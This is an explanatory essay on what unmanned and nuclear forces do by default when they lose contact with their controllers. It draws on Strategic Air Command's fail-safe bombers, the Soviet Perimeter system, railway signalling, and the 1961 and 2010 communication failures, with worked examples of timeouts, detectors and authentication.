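# Fail-safe and fail-deadly defaults when unmanned forces lose contact with their controllers

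## What a force does when its orders stop arriving

Armed forces that act at a distance receive their orders over a link such as a radio channel, a cable or a satellite relay. The link can fail because terrain blocks it, equipment breaks or an enemy jams it, and in a nuclear war the people sending the orders may be dead. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the force will do when it receives nothing. This decision matters most for unmanned forces, which have nobody aboard to improvise.

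One option is for the force to return home. The U.S. Air Force's *Launching of the Strategic Air Command Alert Force* (1956) is a memorandum about nuclear bombers that would take off on an uncertain warning. (Its heading is dated 1956, but the text refers to an instruction of 1 March 1958.) Crews had orders before take-off to fly to a given point on the route and turn back there if they had not received the "go" word, so nobody had to send a recall.

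In the 1970s, Soviet designers feared that an American strike would kill the leadership and leave the country's missiles without a launch order. The nuclear weapons analyst Bruce Blair described their solution in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. Once the general staff had activated the system, now generally known as Perimeter, it monitored for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If it detected both, it composed and transmitted a launch order.

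The controller is the person or body entitled to give a force its orders. The link carries those orders out and carries reports back. A force has a lost link when it no longer receives valid signals from its controller, for any reason. The term therefore covers a jammed channel and also a dead controller whose radio still works. The force's default is what it then does on its own.

Civil aviation uses much the same vocabulary. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, defines lost link for an unmanned aircraft as an interruption or loss of the control link, or a pilot's inability to control the aircraft, after which the aircraft flies a "predictable or planned maneuver". It distinguishes the uplink, which carries commands, from the downlink, which carries the aircraft's status. Either can fail alone, so a pilot may be able to send commands without knowing the aircraft's status, or see what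 the aircraft is doing without being able to stop it.

### Five defaults

The most cautious default, called fail-safe, is for the force to give up the attack unless it receives a new order. The classic example is the bombers of Strategic Air Command, the part of the US Air Force that flew nuclear missions.

A force can also hold or return. A drone circles where it is or flies to a preset point, and pauses its mission until the link comes back. This is hard to distinguish from standing down, since a bomber that stood down also flew home. But unlike a force that has stood down and dropped the attack, one that holds may resume it once contact returns.

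Under a carry-on default the force completes the last order it received. American policy on weapons that engage only targets chosen by a human operator leaves room for this. The US Department of Defense, in the earlier text of its directive on autonomy in weapons, required designers to ensure that such a weapon on an unmanned platform would not, on losing communications, pick targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. That forbids the weapon to find itself new work. It does not forbid the weapon to finish the work it has. (The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon updated it in 2023, as Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes.)

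The controller may instead authorize someone else in advance to make the decision, usually a subordinate commander. This is called predelegation. According to Blair, American commanders traditionally had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost communications with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. He dated variants of this arrangement from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed they were still in force when he wrote.

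The last default is fail-deadly, meaning that loss of contact, alone or together with other signs, leads to an attack. According to Blair, silence alone would not have triggered Perimeter. The system also required explosions, and the general staff had to have switched it on first.

The last three are easy to confuse because each can end in an attack that no leader ordered at the time, but the attacks have different causes. A drone that dives on its target after losing its link is following an earlier order and would have attacked anyway. Under predelegation, a person assesses the situation and may decide not to fire. Only a fail-deadly default makes the loss of contact part of the trigger. Blair called predelegation America's "own version of the doomsday machine", with less gadgetry and more distribution of authority. That is a fair comparison of triggering conditions, but it leaves out the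 officer who could refuse to fire.

A force's default can change during a mission. A drone may hold, then return, then ditch. A bomber waiting for the "go" word had a fail-safe default, but after it received the word, its default was to carry on. Paul Jay of The Real News Network, interviewing the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, summarized Ellsberg's discovery that once the bombers had their order and had flown on, nobody could call them back, even if they were still hours from their targets. Whether a weapon is fail-safe therefore depends on the stage of its flight, and some weapons have no fail-safe stage. The Air Force memorandum recommended the procedure for bombers partly because missiles, once launched on a false alarm, "could not be turned back".

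### Where "fail-safe" comes from

The fail-safe idea is much older than nuclear weapons and comes from the railways. In 1869 George Westinghouse patented a train brake that was applied by compressed air, so a burst pipe left the train without brakes. His automatic brake reversed this a few years later. According to ASME, the American society of mechanical engineers, every vehicle carried its own air reservoir and a control valve, and the brake line stayed under pressure while the train ran. Any drop in pressure applied the brakes, so a train that came apart would stop.

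The dead man's handle applied the same reasoning to train drivers. Electric trains did not need a fireman, so from the end of the nineteenth century the driver worked alone in the cab. According to How It Works' *What is the dead man's handle?*, the controller had a flat knob on a spring so weak that the driver's hand held it down without effort. If he fell ill and let go, the current cut out and the brakes came on. Like the bomber rule, the handle made movement depend on a signal that somebody had to keep supplying.

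Railway engineers also used the phrase early. In *fail safe, antedating 1944?*, an exchange on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Barrett (2021) passed on other members' finds, including "safe failure" in a notice of a signalling patent filed in 1908 and "fail safely" in a 1926 newspaper. Merriam-Webster's *fail-safe* entry dates the first known use of the adjective to 1931 and lists the safeguard on bombing missions as a separate sense. A novel and a film had brought the term to the general public by February 1967, when the London Transport engineer H. W. Hadaway (1967) addressed his fellow signal engineers in *Fail Safe*. He knew of no generally accepted definition, so he defined it as a design quality of signalling equipment, and of the system around it, "that under failure conditions will provide safety for traffic".

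Hadaway describes two types of semaphore signal arm that both count as fail-safe, though the first is plainly better. The first drops to "danger" under its own weight. The second needs a counterweight on a connecting rod to bring it back to "danger", and a broken rod can stop it from returning.

He also drew a deliberately bad signal circuit, the kind a designer might produce if they wanted only to save power. A broken wire in it would show the driver a false green, but a stray current leaking into the wrong wire would safely turn the signal red. In the standard circuit, where current means "go" and no current means "stop", a stray current could produce a false green. Signal engineers accepted this because broken wires and lost power were far more common than stray currents, which they guarded against with better cable and regular maintenance.

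Any force that stands down when it receives no orders has the same weakness. Its default protects against lost contact but not against a false order. In war an enemy may be trying to send that false order, whereas on a railway it comes from a worn cable.

For a weapon, "safe" means only that it does not attack. The Air Force promised the Joint Chiefs an airborne force "without the slightest risk" if the alert proved false, but this was true only of the risk of bombing someone by mistake, because an aircraft could still be lost on the way home. The difference between not attacking and being safe in other respects is greater for drones. The FAA requires a drone's flight to end if the link cannot be restored, and 123ATC's glossary entry *Flight Termination* defines this as deliberately ending an unmanned aircraft's flight after an unrecoverable lost link or a similar failure. That can mean a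 crash. A military drone that comes down intact on the wrong side of the front has not attacked anybody, but the enemy can capture it.

For some other systems, the safe response to losing contact is to keep operating. *Fail safe*, an entry in the dictionary of IALA, the international association of lighthouse authorities, applies the term to a remotely controlled system that keeps providing its service without remote control after a failure. A lighthouse that went dark whenever its control line broke would endanger ships. By IALA's definition, a drone that continued its mission after losing contact would be fail-safe, so for weapons the term is better limited to standing down.

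### Two ways to be wrong

A force that has lost contact with its controller can act without a valid order or fail to act on a real one. No default prevents both mistakes, because the force cannot check what its controller would be ordering.

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the nuclear version of this the always/never problem. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use, and never to go off otherwise. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, took up the phrase in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. He wrote that political authorities had demanded that the military commands be able to destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day and in every conceivable circumstance. Because the commands also had to meet the demand for safety, he wrote, they had been "asked to do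 the impossible".

A fire-alarm executive quoted in the mailing-list exchange wrote in 1921 that a broken railway signal circuit would at worst cause "a needless stoppage of a train". A lost signal mattered more for Strategic Air Command, whose aircraft were briefed to fly home if they didn't receive the "go" word. In tests, the word reached 95% of them. Had the order been real, the other 5% would have turned back. The Air Force expected to get close to 100%, but its tests didn't include enemy attacks on the transmitters.

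Whether a force that loses contact should strike or stand down depends on how likely its controller is to want an attack and how harmful each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability, given the silence, that the controller wants an attack. Let *W* be the harm from an unwanted attack and *F* the harm from failing to carry out a wanted one. Striking has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*W* and standing down has an expected harm of *pF*, so striking is less harmful only when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *F*). If an unwanted attack is 99 times as bad as a missed one, *p* must be greater than 0.99. Radios break far too often for silence alone to make *p* that high, which is presumably why Perimeter's designers added sensors for nuclear explosions, since detecting one raises *p*.

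The calculation treats the enemy's behaviour as fixed, but an enemy who knows the default may act on it, which matters a great deal to nuclear planners. The enemy has more reason to cut the link if that disarms the force, and less if it brings retaliation. Vipin Narang, in the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), observes that some states cannot accept a force that would "fail impotent" in the worst case, and that this may lead them to change their arrangements as a crisis unfolds. A state that is cautious in peacetime can therefore become much less cautious in a crisis, when caution matters most.

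Each default divides the two errors differently.

| Default | Link lost, controller does not want an attack | Link lost, controller wants an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stand down | No attack | No attack: the real order fails |
| Hold or return | No attack | The attack waits for the link and may come too late |
| Carry on | An attack already ordered goes ahead, even if the controller has changed his mind | An attack already ordered goes ahead; a new one does not |
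| Hand over | The subordinate decides, perhaps wrongly | The subordinate decides, perhaps wrongly |
| Strike | An unwanted attack, if any other required signs are also present | The attack happens, if any other required signs are also present |

The carry-on default is the only one whose result depends on the controller's last order, so it works well when orders rarely change and badly when the controller has just decided to withdraw one.

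### What a crew adds

Several of these cases involved people. Bombers had crews, predelegation relies on officers, and even Perimeter kept a small team for what Blair called "certain mechanical procedures". The cases are still relevant to unmanned forces because these people followed written rules in the form that software now uses. A flight computer could follow "If the 'go' word has not arrived by this point, turn back" with hardly any translation. The record of people following such rules is some of the best evidence about the rules themselves.

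The behavior of crewed forces is imperfect evidence of how unmanned ones will behave, because a person can doubt a signal. A crew may notice that an order makes no sense given what else it knows, or that the radio has been unreliable all week, and it may ask for a repeat or delay acting. An unmanned force checks a signal only if someone designed it to, for example by verifying a code, comparing a second sensor or waiting for a confirming message, and it checks only what the designer thought of.

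Railwaymen argued over this in 1916. A contributor to the *Railway Age Gazette* that year, also quoted in the mailing-list exchange, objected that the automatic train stop did not fail safely, since it took from the engineer "the use of his intelligence" in handling the brakes. Hadaway met the same difficulty on London's Victoria Line, where driving and route-setting were to be automatic. He said that without the driver's and signalman's supervision, more depended on the equipment. He therefore doubled the relays, so that if one stuck when it should have opened, the other would still break the circuit. This protected against a stuck relay but did not replace a signalman who could notice that something looked odd.

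Perimeter went further than the Victoria Line because its launch orders would have gone straight to the missiles. Blair wrote that the salvo needed no participation by local crews, so any doubts they had would not have affected the launch.

Doubt does not always help. A crew that can question a false order can also question a real one, and officers who can hold back without permission may be able to go ahead without it. People make both kinds of error, and less predictably than a relay does. We cannot tell from the historical record how much their judgement was worth. According to a Hudson Institute paper on nuclear decision time, false alarms have occurred and none has led to a nuclear catastrophe, but such incidents are hard to interpret, a difficulty Sagan has called "the catch 22 of close calls". The alarms may have come to nothing because the procedures were sound, because somebody on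 duty used good judgement, or because the two countries were lucky. Of these, only sound procedures would carry over intact to an unmanned force.

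## How a force decides that contact is lost

When a radio picks up nothing, it is very hard to tell why. A broken transmitter, a hill, a jammer and a dead controller call for very different responses, but they look much the same at the receiving end. So does a controller who has stopped transmitting to avoid giving away their position.

A force can lose contact for quite ordinary reasons. Air Defense Command's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* lists fishing trawlers severing undersea cables among the early troubles of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, the American radars that watched for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The line would have gone dead in the same way if a Soviet ship had cut those cables on the eve of a war.

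On 23 May 1967, a solar storm interfered with radio and radar. According to National Geographic, officers at Strategic Air Command had less than 30 minutes to work out whether the interference was natural or was Soviet cover for a nuclear attack. The space physicist Delores Knipp told CBS News that Air Force space weather officers were trying to convince the chain of command that the Sun was responsible while Strategic Air Command was making more aircraft ready to launch.

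A receiver can narrow down the possible causes of lost contact a little by measuring how much radio energy arrives, because a jammer fills the channel with noise while a failed transmitter leaves it quiet. But faulty equipment can also fill a channel with noise, as American missile crews found in 2010.

### Heartbeat and timeout

A force can infer from silence that contact is lost only if a signal was due. If it receives an order twice a week, it cannot tell a broken link from a week without orders. The usual solution is a heartbeat, a signal that the controller's equipment sends at regular intervals to show that the link works. Each valid heartbeat resets a clock on the force. If the clock reaches a preset limit, the timeout, the force treats contact as lost and starts its default. Designers may also require several good heartbeats in a row, for example ten, before the force treats contact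 as restored. This keeps a force at the edge of radio range from switching between its mission and its default every few seconds.

A heartbeat tests the link only in the direction it travels. For the controller to confirm the link as well, the force has to reply, and the reply can be lost even when the heartbeat arrives. The controller may then believe that a drone is flying home when it is still receiving the heartbeat and continuing its mission.

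Choosing the timeout is the hard part. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone should receive one heartbeat a second and that each has an independent 5% chance of going missing. If a single miss counted as lost contact, the drone would declare a loss about 4,100 times a day. The chance of missing three given heartbeats in a row is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.000125, so over the 86,400 seconds in a day, a timeout of three misses produces about ten false alarms. A timeout of five misses adds two seconds of waiting and cuts false alarms by a factor of 400, to about one every 39 days.

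Failures on real links come in clusters. A drone that flies behind a hill, for example, misses every heartbeat until it comes out again. Multiplying 5% by itself is valid only if the misses are independent.

Suppose the average stays at 5%, but after one miss the next heartbeat has an 80% chance of going missing too. There are now fewer separate interruptions, about 860 a day, but they last longer. About 550 of them reach three misses and 350 reach five, so the longer timeout barely helps. To get back to one false alarm in about 39 days, the drone would have to wait for 48 misses. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would fly more than a kilometre in that time with nobody able to stop it.

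A designer who measures only the average rate of lost signals can misjudge the false-alarm rate by a factor of thousands, because false alarms depend on the distribution of outage lengths, which an enemy can change by jamming. A longer timeout filters out short interruptions of every kind, but it cannot distinguish a long harmless outage from a long hostile one.

### When silence is evidence of an attack

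A drone that flies home on a false alarm wastes a flight, which its operators can sometimes tolerate. If a force might strike when contact is lost, its designers need to know how likely an attack is to have caused the silence. Under the threshold from the previous section, the force should strike only if *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *F*), where *W* is the harm of a mistaken strike and *F* is the harm of wrongly failing to strike. For a force meant only for retaliation, *p* is now the probability that a real attack is under way, because the controller wants a strike only if the enemy has attacked.

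Suppose, again with invented figures, that the link suffers 20 harmless outages a year, that the chance of an enemy attack in any year is one in 1,000, and that an attack always cuts the link. Over 1,000 years there would be, on average, 20,000 harmless outages and one attack. So when the link goes silent, the chance that an attack caused it is about one in 20,000.

Designers can add a detector, such as one that senses nuclear explosions, as Perimeter's designers did. Suppose the detector catches 95% of attacks and gives a false reading in one of every 10,000 harmless outages. The table shows the results over the same million years with one such detector and with two.

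| What the force observes | Cases with a real attack | Cases without one | Probability of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence alone | 1,000 | 20,000,000 | 0.005% |
| Silence, and its only detector fires | 950 | 2,000 | 32% |
| Silence, and two independent detectors both fire | about 900 | 0.2 | over 99.9% |
| Silence, and only one of the two fires | 95 | 4,000 | 2% |
| Silence, and both fire, but one harmless outage in 1,000 has a cause that also trips both | about 900 | 20,000 | 4% |

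A positive reading from one detector raises *p*, the probability of an attack, more than six-thousandfold, but only to 32%. At that level a strike is the less harmful choice only if failing to retaliate is more than twice as bad as launching a nuclear attack on a country that has done nothing. A positive reading from a second independent detector raises *p* past even the 0.99 threshold of the earlier example, but a force that requires both readings will miss almost 10% of real attacks instead of 5%.

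The last row is the most worrying because a shared cause that accompanies only one outage in 1,000 lowers the probability from near certainty to 4%. Keeping *p* above 0.99 with these detectors would require outages in which both fire falsely to happen less than once in about 110,000 years. No force can establish that from its operating record, so its designers have to argue from the wiring diagram, which can be wrong, that nothing connects the detectors to each other or to the link.

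Shared causes of failure are easy to find. The solar storm of 1967, for example, disturbed radio and radar together. Hayes (2018), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, summarized a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defense secretary. Carter thought it very unlikely that redundant sensors would all give false information on the same day, unless they shared a way of failing. He was more worried about partial failures, which leave officers to draw conclusions from a mixture of true and false readings. He described conflicting sensor data as "the norm in the warning system". The table's fourth row shows such a conflict, in which the second detector's failure to fire is evidence against an attack. According to Hayes's summary, too many extra sensors may make both kinds of error more likely, because they add conflicting information and need more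 complicated machinery to process it.

The detectors' own error rates are also hard to know in advance. On 5 October 1960, days after the first of the warning radars began operating at Thule in Greenland, the rising moon set off the highest level of alarm. According to Air Defense Command, staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of where missiles would land followed it. Engineers fixed that problem, but then vehicles driving near the antennas caused false reports, and later satellites and their fragments did too. Each fix worked, but nobody could have included these errors in a figure such as "one in 10,000" before they happened. The Bomb Alarm System, an American network for sensing nuclear detonations at likely targets, was also subject to errors and breakdowns, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans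 and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Pentagon.

Independent checks sometimes work as intended. On 3 and 6 June 1980, computers at the North American air defence headquarters, NORAD, produced false alerts, apparently because a 46-cent chip had failed. Bomber crews started their engines. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the alert actions ended because the missile warning systems showed nothing unusual. The chip corrupted the computers' output but did not affect the sensors, so anyone who checked the sensors could discover the error.

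A force can treat interference with its sensors as evidence of an attack. Wainstein and colleagues note that an enemy could deceive, black out or attack the early-warning radars, but that the Americans could treat any of these as a possible sign of attack. An enemy who blinded the radars would therefore risk giving up surprise. This reasoning holds only if the radars rarely go blind for other reasons, and in November 1961 they appeared to go blind when there was no attack.

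### The failed switch of November 1961

At about five in the morning on 24 November 1961, lights on a signal board at Strategic Air Command's underground headquarters in Omaha indicated a problem with the early-warning radars. The officers knew that an enemy might well begin an attack by destroying the radars. They tried to check with the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too.

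*4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), the Washington Star report that made the incident public, describes what they knew at that moment. The Berlin crisis was at its height, but there were no intelligence reports of Soviet preparations for a strike. According to intelligence assessments, an attack at that time would also only wound the United States and would ensure the Soviet Union's own destruction. This suggested that an attack was unlikely. The duplicate circuits pointed the other way, because in theory they made it impossible for the lines to fail at the same moment as the radars. Soviet missiles could have arrived within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic.

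Without waiting for an explanation, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, used the red telephone to his bases to order every bomber on alert to taxi to the runway and be ready to take off. The lines came back after just over four minutes, but headquarters let the bombers keep moving as a precaution. Twelve and a half minutes after Power's first order, half of the command's bombers were waiting to take off, and he then sent them back to routine alert.

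The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) gives a somewhat different ending, in which the alert was called off after an American bomber circling over Thule contacted the radar station. The two accounts could both be true if the bomber reported at about the time the lines were repaired, though neither source mentions both events. Either way, the bomber was a useful check because it could reach Thule without a telephone line through Colorado.

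The cause was a single AT&T switch in Colorado. AT&T had assured the government that it had provided redundant circuits, but it had not. Fryklund reported that the backup lines all ran together at one point, and that the trouble occurred there. Air Defense Command describes two routes south from Thule. One was an undersea cable to Newfoundland followed by microwave relays through Canada and the United States. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and then to Labrador, where commercial circuits took over. Both ended at Colorado Springs, which then supplied the display in Omaha. Despite thousands of miles of separate routes, a fault in Colorado could cut off both Strategic Air Command's radar data and the telephone line it would use to ask about them.

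The backup circuits also made the false alarm worse. Officers who knew they had only one line would have suspected a fault in it. Because these officers believed the circuits were independent, a simultaneous failure looked to them like an attack. They applied the reasoning in the third row of the table to equipment that belonged in the last row. Software based on the same wiring diagram would have made the same mistake, with no reason to delay its response.

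Power's response was still sensible, because it would do little harm if there was no attack. The probability of attack needed to justify an action depends on the action. If losing the bombers on the ground would be a million times as bad as rushing them to the runways needlessly, the threshold for sending them there is about one in a million. In the invented example, silence alone puts the probability at one in 20,000, well above that threshold. Dropping bombs would require a far higher probability. A force can therefore act safely on weak evidence only if it has a reversible step between doing nothing and attacking.

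A five-minute timeout would have prevented the alarm, because the outage was shorter than that. But in a real attack, it would have used up a third of the 15 minutes of warning that the radars could provide.

### Fifty missiles out of contact in October 2010

The failure at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming on 23 October 2010 lasted about 45 minutes, too long for any practical timeout to filter out. It affected a squadron of 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the American total. Buried cables connect the missiles to five underground launch centres, each of which normally controls ten.

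The centres take turns on a shared channel to send every missile electronic queries about its condition, which amounts to a heartbeat with a reply. Investigators found that a replacement circuit card in one computer was an eighth of an inch short of fully seated, according to the Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*. Air Force spokesman Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas said that one centre "didn't wait to take its turn". He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the queries fell out of step and created a logjam, like 50 people trying to talk at once on one walkie-talkie frequency.

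The heartbeat messages used to test the link had therefore blocked it. Sending heartbeats more often helps a force notice a failure sooner, but on a shared channel it also adds to the traffic that can collide.

The crews found the faulty centre by elimination. Lieutenant General Frank Klotz, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear forces, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause* that normal communications returned within about 46 minutes, when crews isolated the centre and shut it down. They switched control of all 50 missiles to a single centre and then brought most of the others back. Cronk (2010) reported for the Pentagon's news service, in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, that security forces with television cameras meanwhile inspected all 50 launch sites. The inspection took several hours. As in 1961, people resolved their doubts by checking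 in a way that did not depend on the failed equipment, which an unmanned force can do only if its designers provided for it.

The missiles stayed where they were because that was their default when they lost contact with the launch centres. People later disagreed about whether this had been safe. Thomas said that there was never any danger of an unauthorized launch, that backup safety and control systems were available throughout, and that the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected". Officials added that an airborne control centre could have taken over if the president had ordered a launch.

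Blair, a former missile launch officer, objected that most of the discussion concerned readiness. The Union of Concerned Scientists quotes him pointing out that the underground centres had "lost their ability to detect and cancel any unauthorized launch attempts". The Air Force has not said publicly whether any of the backups could have cancelled a launch. Blair's objection is serious for any force that stands down when it hears nothing, because if the force relies partly on a colleague to cancel false orders over the link, it loses that protection when the link fails.

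The investigators wrote that the scenario "sounded very familiar". The same fault had occurred in 1998, and the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations made then. One was to lay a straightedge across the tops of the circuit cards after replacing any of them. Outages can cluster over years as well as seconds when their cause isn't fixed.

### Telling a valid signal from a forged one

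During those 45 minutes, the Warren crews were receiving what Thomas, quoted by Cronk, called "unverifiable info". A link can therefore be lost while the channel still carries traffic. The opposite and more dangerous mistake is to accept any signal in the right format. An enemy can send one, so a working link does not prove who is at the other end.

The default affects which message an enemy would forge. If the force stands down when contact is lost, the enemy would forge the order to attack. If the force goes home or strikes, the enemy may prefer to forge the heartbeat. It could cut off the real controller and send its own heartbeats, so that a drone's timeout never expired and the drone kept circling until it ran out of fuel.

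Authentication checks that a signal comes from the controller. Commonly, the controller and the force share a secret key. The controller's equipment uses the key and each message to calculate a short code, which it sends with the message. The force repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if the codes match. An enemy could record a genuine message and replay it later, so each message also carries a serial number or a time, which is included in the calculation. The force rejects old messages.

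A short code is vulnerable to guessing. An enemy sending one guess a second could try all million possibilities for a fixed six-digit code in less than twelve days. The force could stop listening after a few wrong attempts, but then the enemy could cut it off by sending wrong codes. A longer code makes guessing impractical but requires sending more data through a channel that may be noisy or jammed. Noise can also damage a genuine order so that it fails the check, and the force then treats the order as if it had never arrived.

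In the American war plan of 1961, as Wainstein and colleagues describe it, the whole attack depended on a "go code" that was short, simple and prepared in advance so that it could get through communications damaged by nuclear war. Bombers in the air were to act on the code only if it was authenticated. Nobody could call off the attack afterwards, so an attack triggered by a forged code that passed the check could not have been stopped either.

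For missiles such as the Minuteman, the Air Force later added systems that required coded signals from higher headquarters before a crew could prepare and fire. Such safeguards could make weapons slower or less reliable when leaders wanted to use them. The White House and the defense secretary's office frequently clashed with the Joint Chiefs and the operational commanders over this version of the always/never problem, which concerned how much proof to require before a weapon could be used.

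Even perfect authentication proves only that the sender has the key. If someone captures a command post with its codes intact, their orders and heartbeat signals will pass every check, and the force's lost-contact default will not trigger.

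## Forces that stand down unless the order is renewed

For its first ten years, Strategic Air Command flew from bases that the Soviet Union could barely threaten. Those bases became more vulnerable in the mid-1950s, according to *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), the command's history of its alert force. The Soviet Union now had thermonuclear weapons and a growing fleet of long-range bombers, and it was developing intercontinental missiles. American planners expected it to rely on surprise because its forces were still weaker than theirs, and bombers parked on airfields were easy targets for a surprise attack.

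RAND, a research organization under contract to the Air Force, had been studying the problem since 1951. Its report *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) concluded that a sensibly planned surprise attack could prevent the United States from hitting back on any large scale. The report projected that 15 of the command's 30 home bases would have too little warning in 1957, because they lay less than 300 nautical miles inside the radar line. Under existing plans, bombs would fall on the bases an average of 45 minutes after the first enemy bomber crossed that line.

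Some of the fear behind such studies rested on intelligence that overestimated Soviet missile numbers. Burr (2010) describes a 1960 Air Force briefing that predicted 125 Soviet intercontinental missiles for 1961 and 490 for 1963, when the real numbers were 16 and 122. RAND's argument did not depend on large numbers, though, since a single bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy many modern aircraft on the ground.

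### Taking off on a doubtful alarm

Under its rules at the time, the command would consider evacuating its bases only after the air defence commander had declared one of the national alerts. These alerts disrupted civilian life so badly that he could declare them only on clear evidence, which a competent attacker would not provide until the bombs were falling.

RAND proposed a series of graded responses that required more evidence as the consequences of a mistake grew worse. Preparing the bombers and launching them would come early, on ambiguous signs. Firing missiles or committing bombers to an attack would come last, because "their cost is the cost of World War III". RAND accepted that this meant responding to false alarms. It argued that a command that never did so could not be sure of responding in time to a real attack.

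Takeoff could be an early step only if it did not commit anyone to war, so RAND specified that the bombers should fly under a fail-safe procedure. Without it, the analysts wrote, the decision to launch was nearly the final decision, and it was the final one if nobody could recall the aircraft.

General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, made the same case to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the memorandum on the "go" word. The number CSAFM-72-58 in the State Department's edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* supports 1958 as the document's true date. White complained of poor warning, slow decisions and a lack of authority to launch the alert force. He said he had already told Strategic Air Command to launch it automatically in a defence emergency. The fail-safe default made this instruction easier to defend, because an officer who sent the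 bombers up was not deciding to start a war.

White argued for using bombers in this way because he thought the coming missile-warning radars would probably pick up false targets, at least at first. Nobody could turn back a missile fired on such a warning, but the United States could send up bombers and wait. The Air Force built its missiles without a fail-safe stage, though engineers could in principle add one, as they did on test ranges.

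### From the runway to the turnaround point

The procedure, which the command later called positive control, began when unidentified shapes appeared on radar. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, General Thomas Power or a deputy would then choose one of scores of prepared war plans and send it to any or all of some 70 bases. The alert crews took off for their turnaround points, which were outside enemy territory and changed with every mission.

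A bomber crew that reached the turnaround point without a valid "go" code went home. If the country's leaders decided on war, headquarters would send the code through the Air Force's worldwide network to ground stations near the bombers' routes, which would radio it to each aircraft. The crew then had to check that the message was genuine. *The SAC Mentality* (Deaile, 2007) describes navigators decoding emergency messages to find out whether an alert was a real launch or another exercise.

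The turnaround point acts as a timeout set by distance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bomber flies at 800 kilometres an hour and its turnaround point is 4,000 kilometres from base. The leadership then has five hours after take-off to find out whether the attack is real, compared with the 15 minutes or so of warning the Arctic radars could give of a missile attack. A more distant point would give the leadership more time, but it would bring the bomber closer to Soviet radar and leave it less fuel for the return.

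Planners could have used the opposite rule and let crews fly on unless they received a recall order. Power gave one reason against this in October 1957, when he wrote that redirecting the bombers by high-frequency radio after launch would be "next to impossible". Wainstein and colleagues think he was probably exaggerating, since he was also asking for new radios. But if he was even partly right, a recall would have been an unreliable way to stop a nuclear attack.

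### What a 95% delivery rate means

At the 95% delivery rate in White's tests, five of every 100 bombers would miss the "go" order and turn back in a real war. Under a recall rule with equally good radios, five of every 100 would miss the recall after a false alarm and carry out a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union.

Suppose that jamming cuts message delivery to 60%. In a real war, 40 of the 100 bombers turn back, and the command would need about 158 in the air to get 95 past the turnaround point. That is a severe loss for a deterrent force, and the enemy can inflict it without shooting down any aircraft. On a false alarm, the same jamming does no harm because every crew was going home anyway, whereas under a recall rule 40 bombers would miss the recall and continue to their targets.

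Assigning two bombers to each target helps if their radios fail independently. If each bomber has a 95% chance of receiving the renewed order, both would turn back for one target in 400. With a 60% chance, both would turn back for about one in six. But a jammer or a wrecked transmitter would tend to cut off every aircraft on the same route, so the second bomber would have to take a different one.

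The 95% may also overstate the system's reliability. Wainstein and colleagues describe a trial called NOAHS ARK, which ran from 15 November 1957 to 15 January 1958. Crews flew along 12 general routes and tried to pick up the "go" code from ground stations before the turnaround point, then reported to headquarters which messages they had received. Of 65 missions, 50 succeeded, or 77%. Each participating air force was supposed to schedule at least six missions on every route, or at least 72 each, so the command seems to have flown fewer than it intended.

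The two figures need not conflict, because a mission could involve several aircraft and White was counting aircraft. He may also have included later flights. The reasons for failure matter more than either figure. The main ones were badly briefed crews and deficiencies at supporting ground facilities, which occurred in peacetime and would have affected crews in a war as well, in addition to any jamming.

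By March 1960 the command had a better radio system for reaching its bombers, with four ground stations. Wainstein and colleagues judged that it made positive control highly reliable, but warned that nuclear explosions might black out the signals and that the transmitters were fixed and unprotected. An enemy would have had far fewer targets in the four stations than in 70 bases. Other radios existed, and from February 1961 the command kept a headquarters in the air at all times, which would have been harder to hit.

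Power liked to say that without communications, "all I command is my desk". If an attack destroyed the headquarters and the transmitters before the bombers reached their turnaround points, the crews would follow their instructions and fly home even though war had begun, unless someone else had the authority to send the order to proceed.

### The Soviet complaint of April 1958

Radar can detect a bomber but cannot show what orders its crew has. In April 1958 the Soviet Union asked the UN Security Council to take urgent measures against flights by American aircraft carrying nuclear bombs towards its frontiers. General Thomas Power, the head of US Strategic Air Command, had helped create the impression that such flights were routine. He told reporters in November 1957 that part of his command was in the air day and night, and that the planes "don't carry bows and arrows".

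According to Christian Herter, a senior State Department official, in *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter*, President Eisenhower was distressed that press releases cleared by the Defense Department had led to the protest. Herter afterwards sent the White House evidence that the "Fail Safe" idea had been public since the previous November. There was a case for publicity, because the rule could reassure Soviet officers only if they knew that the bombers would turn back.

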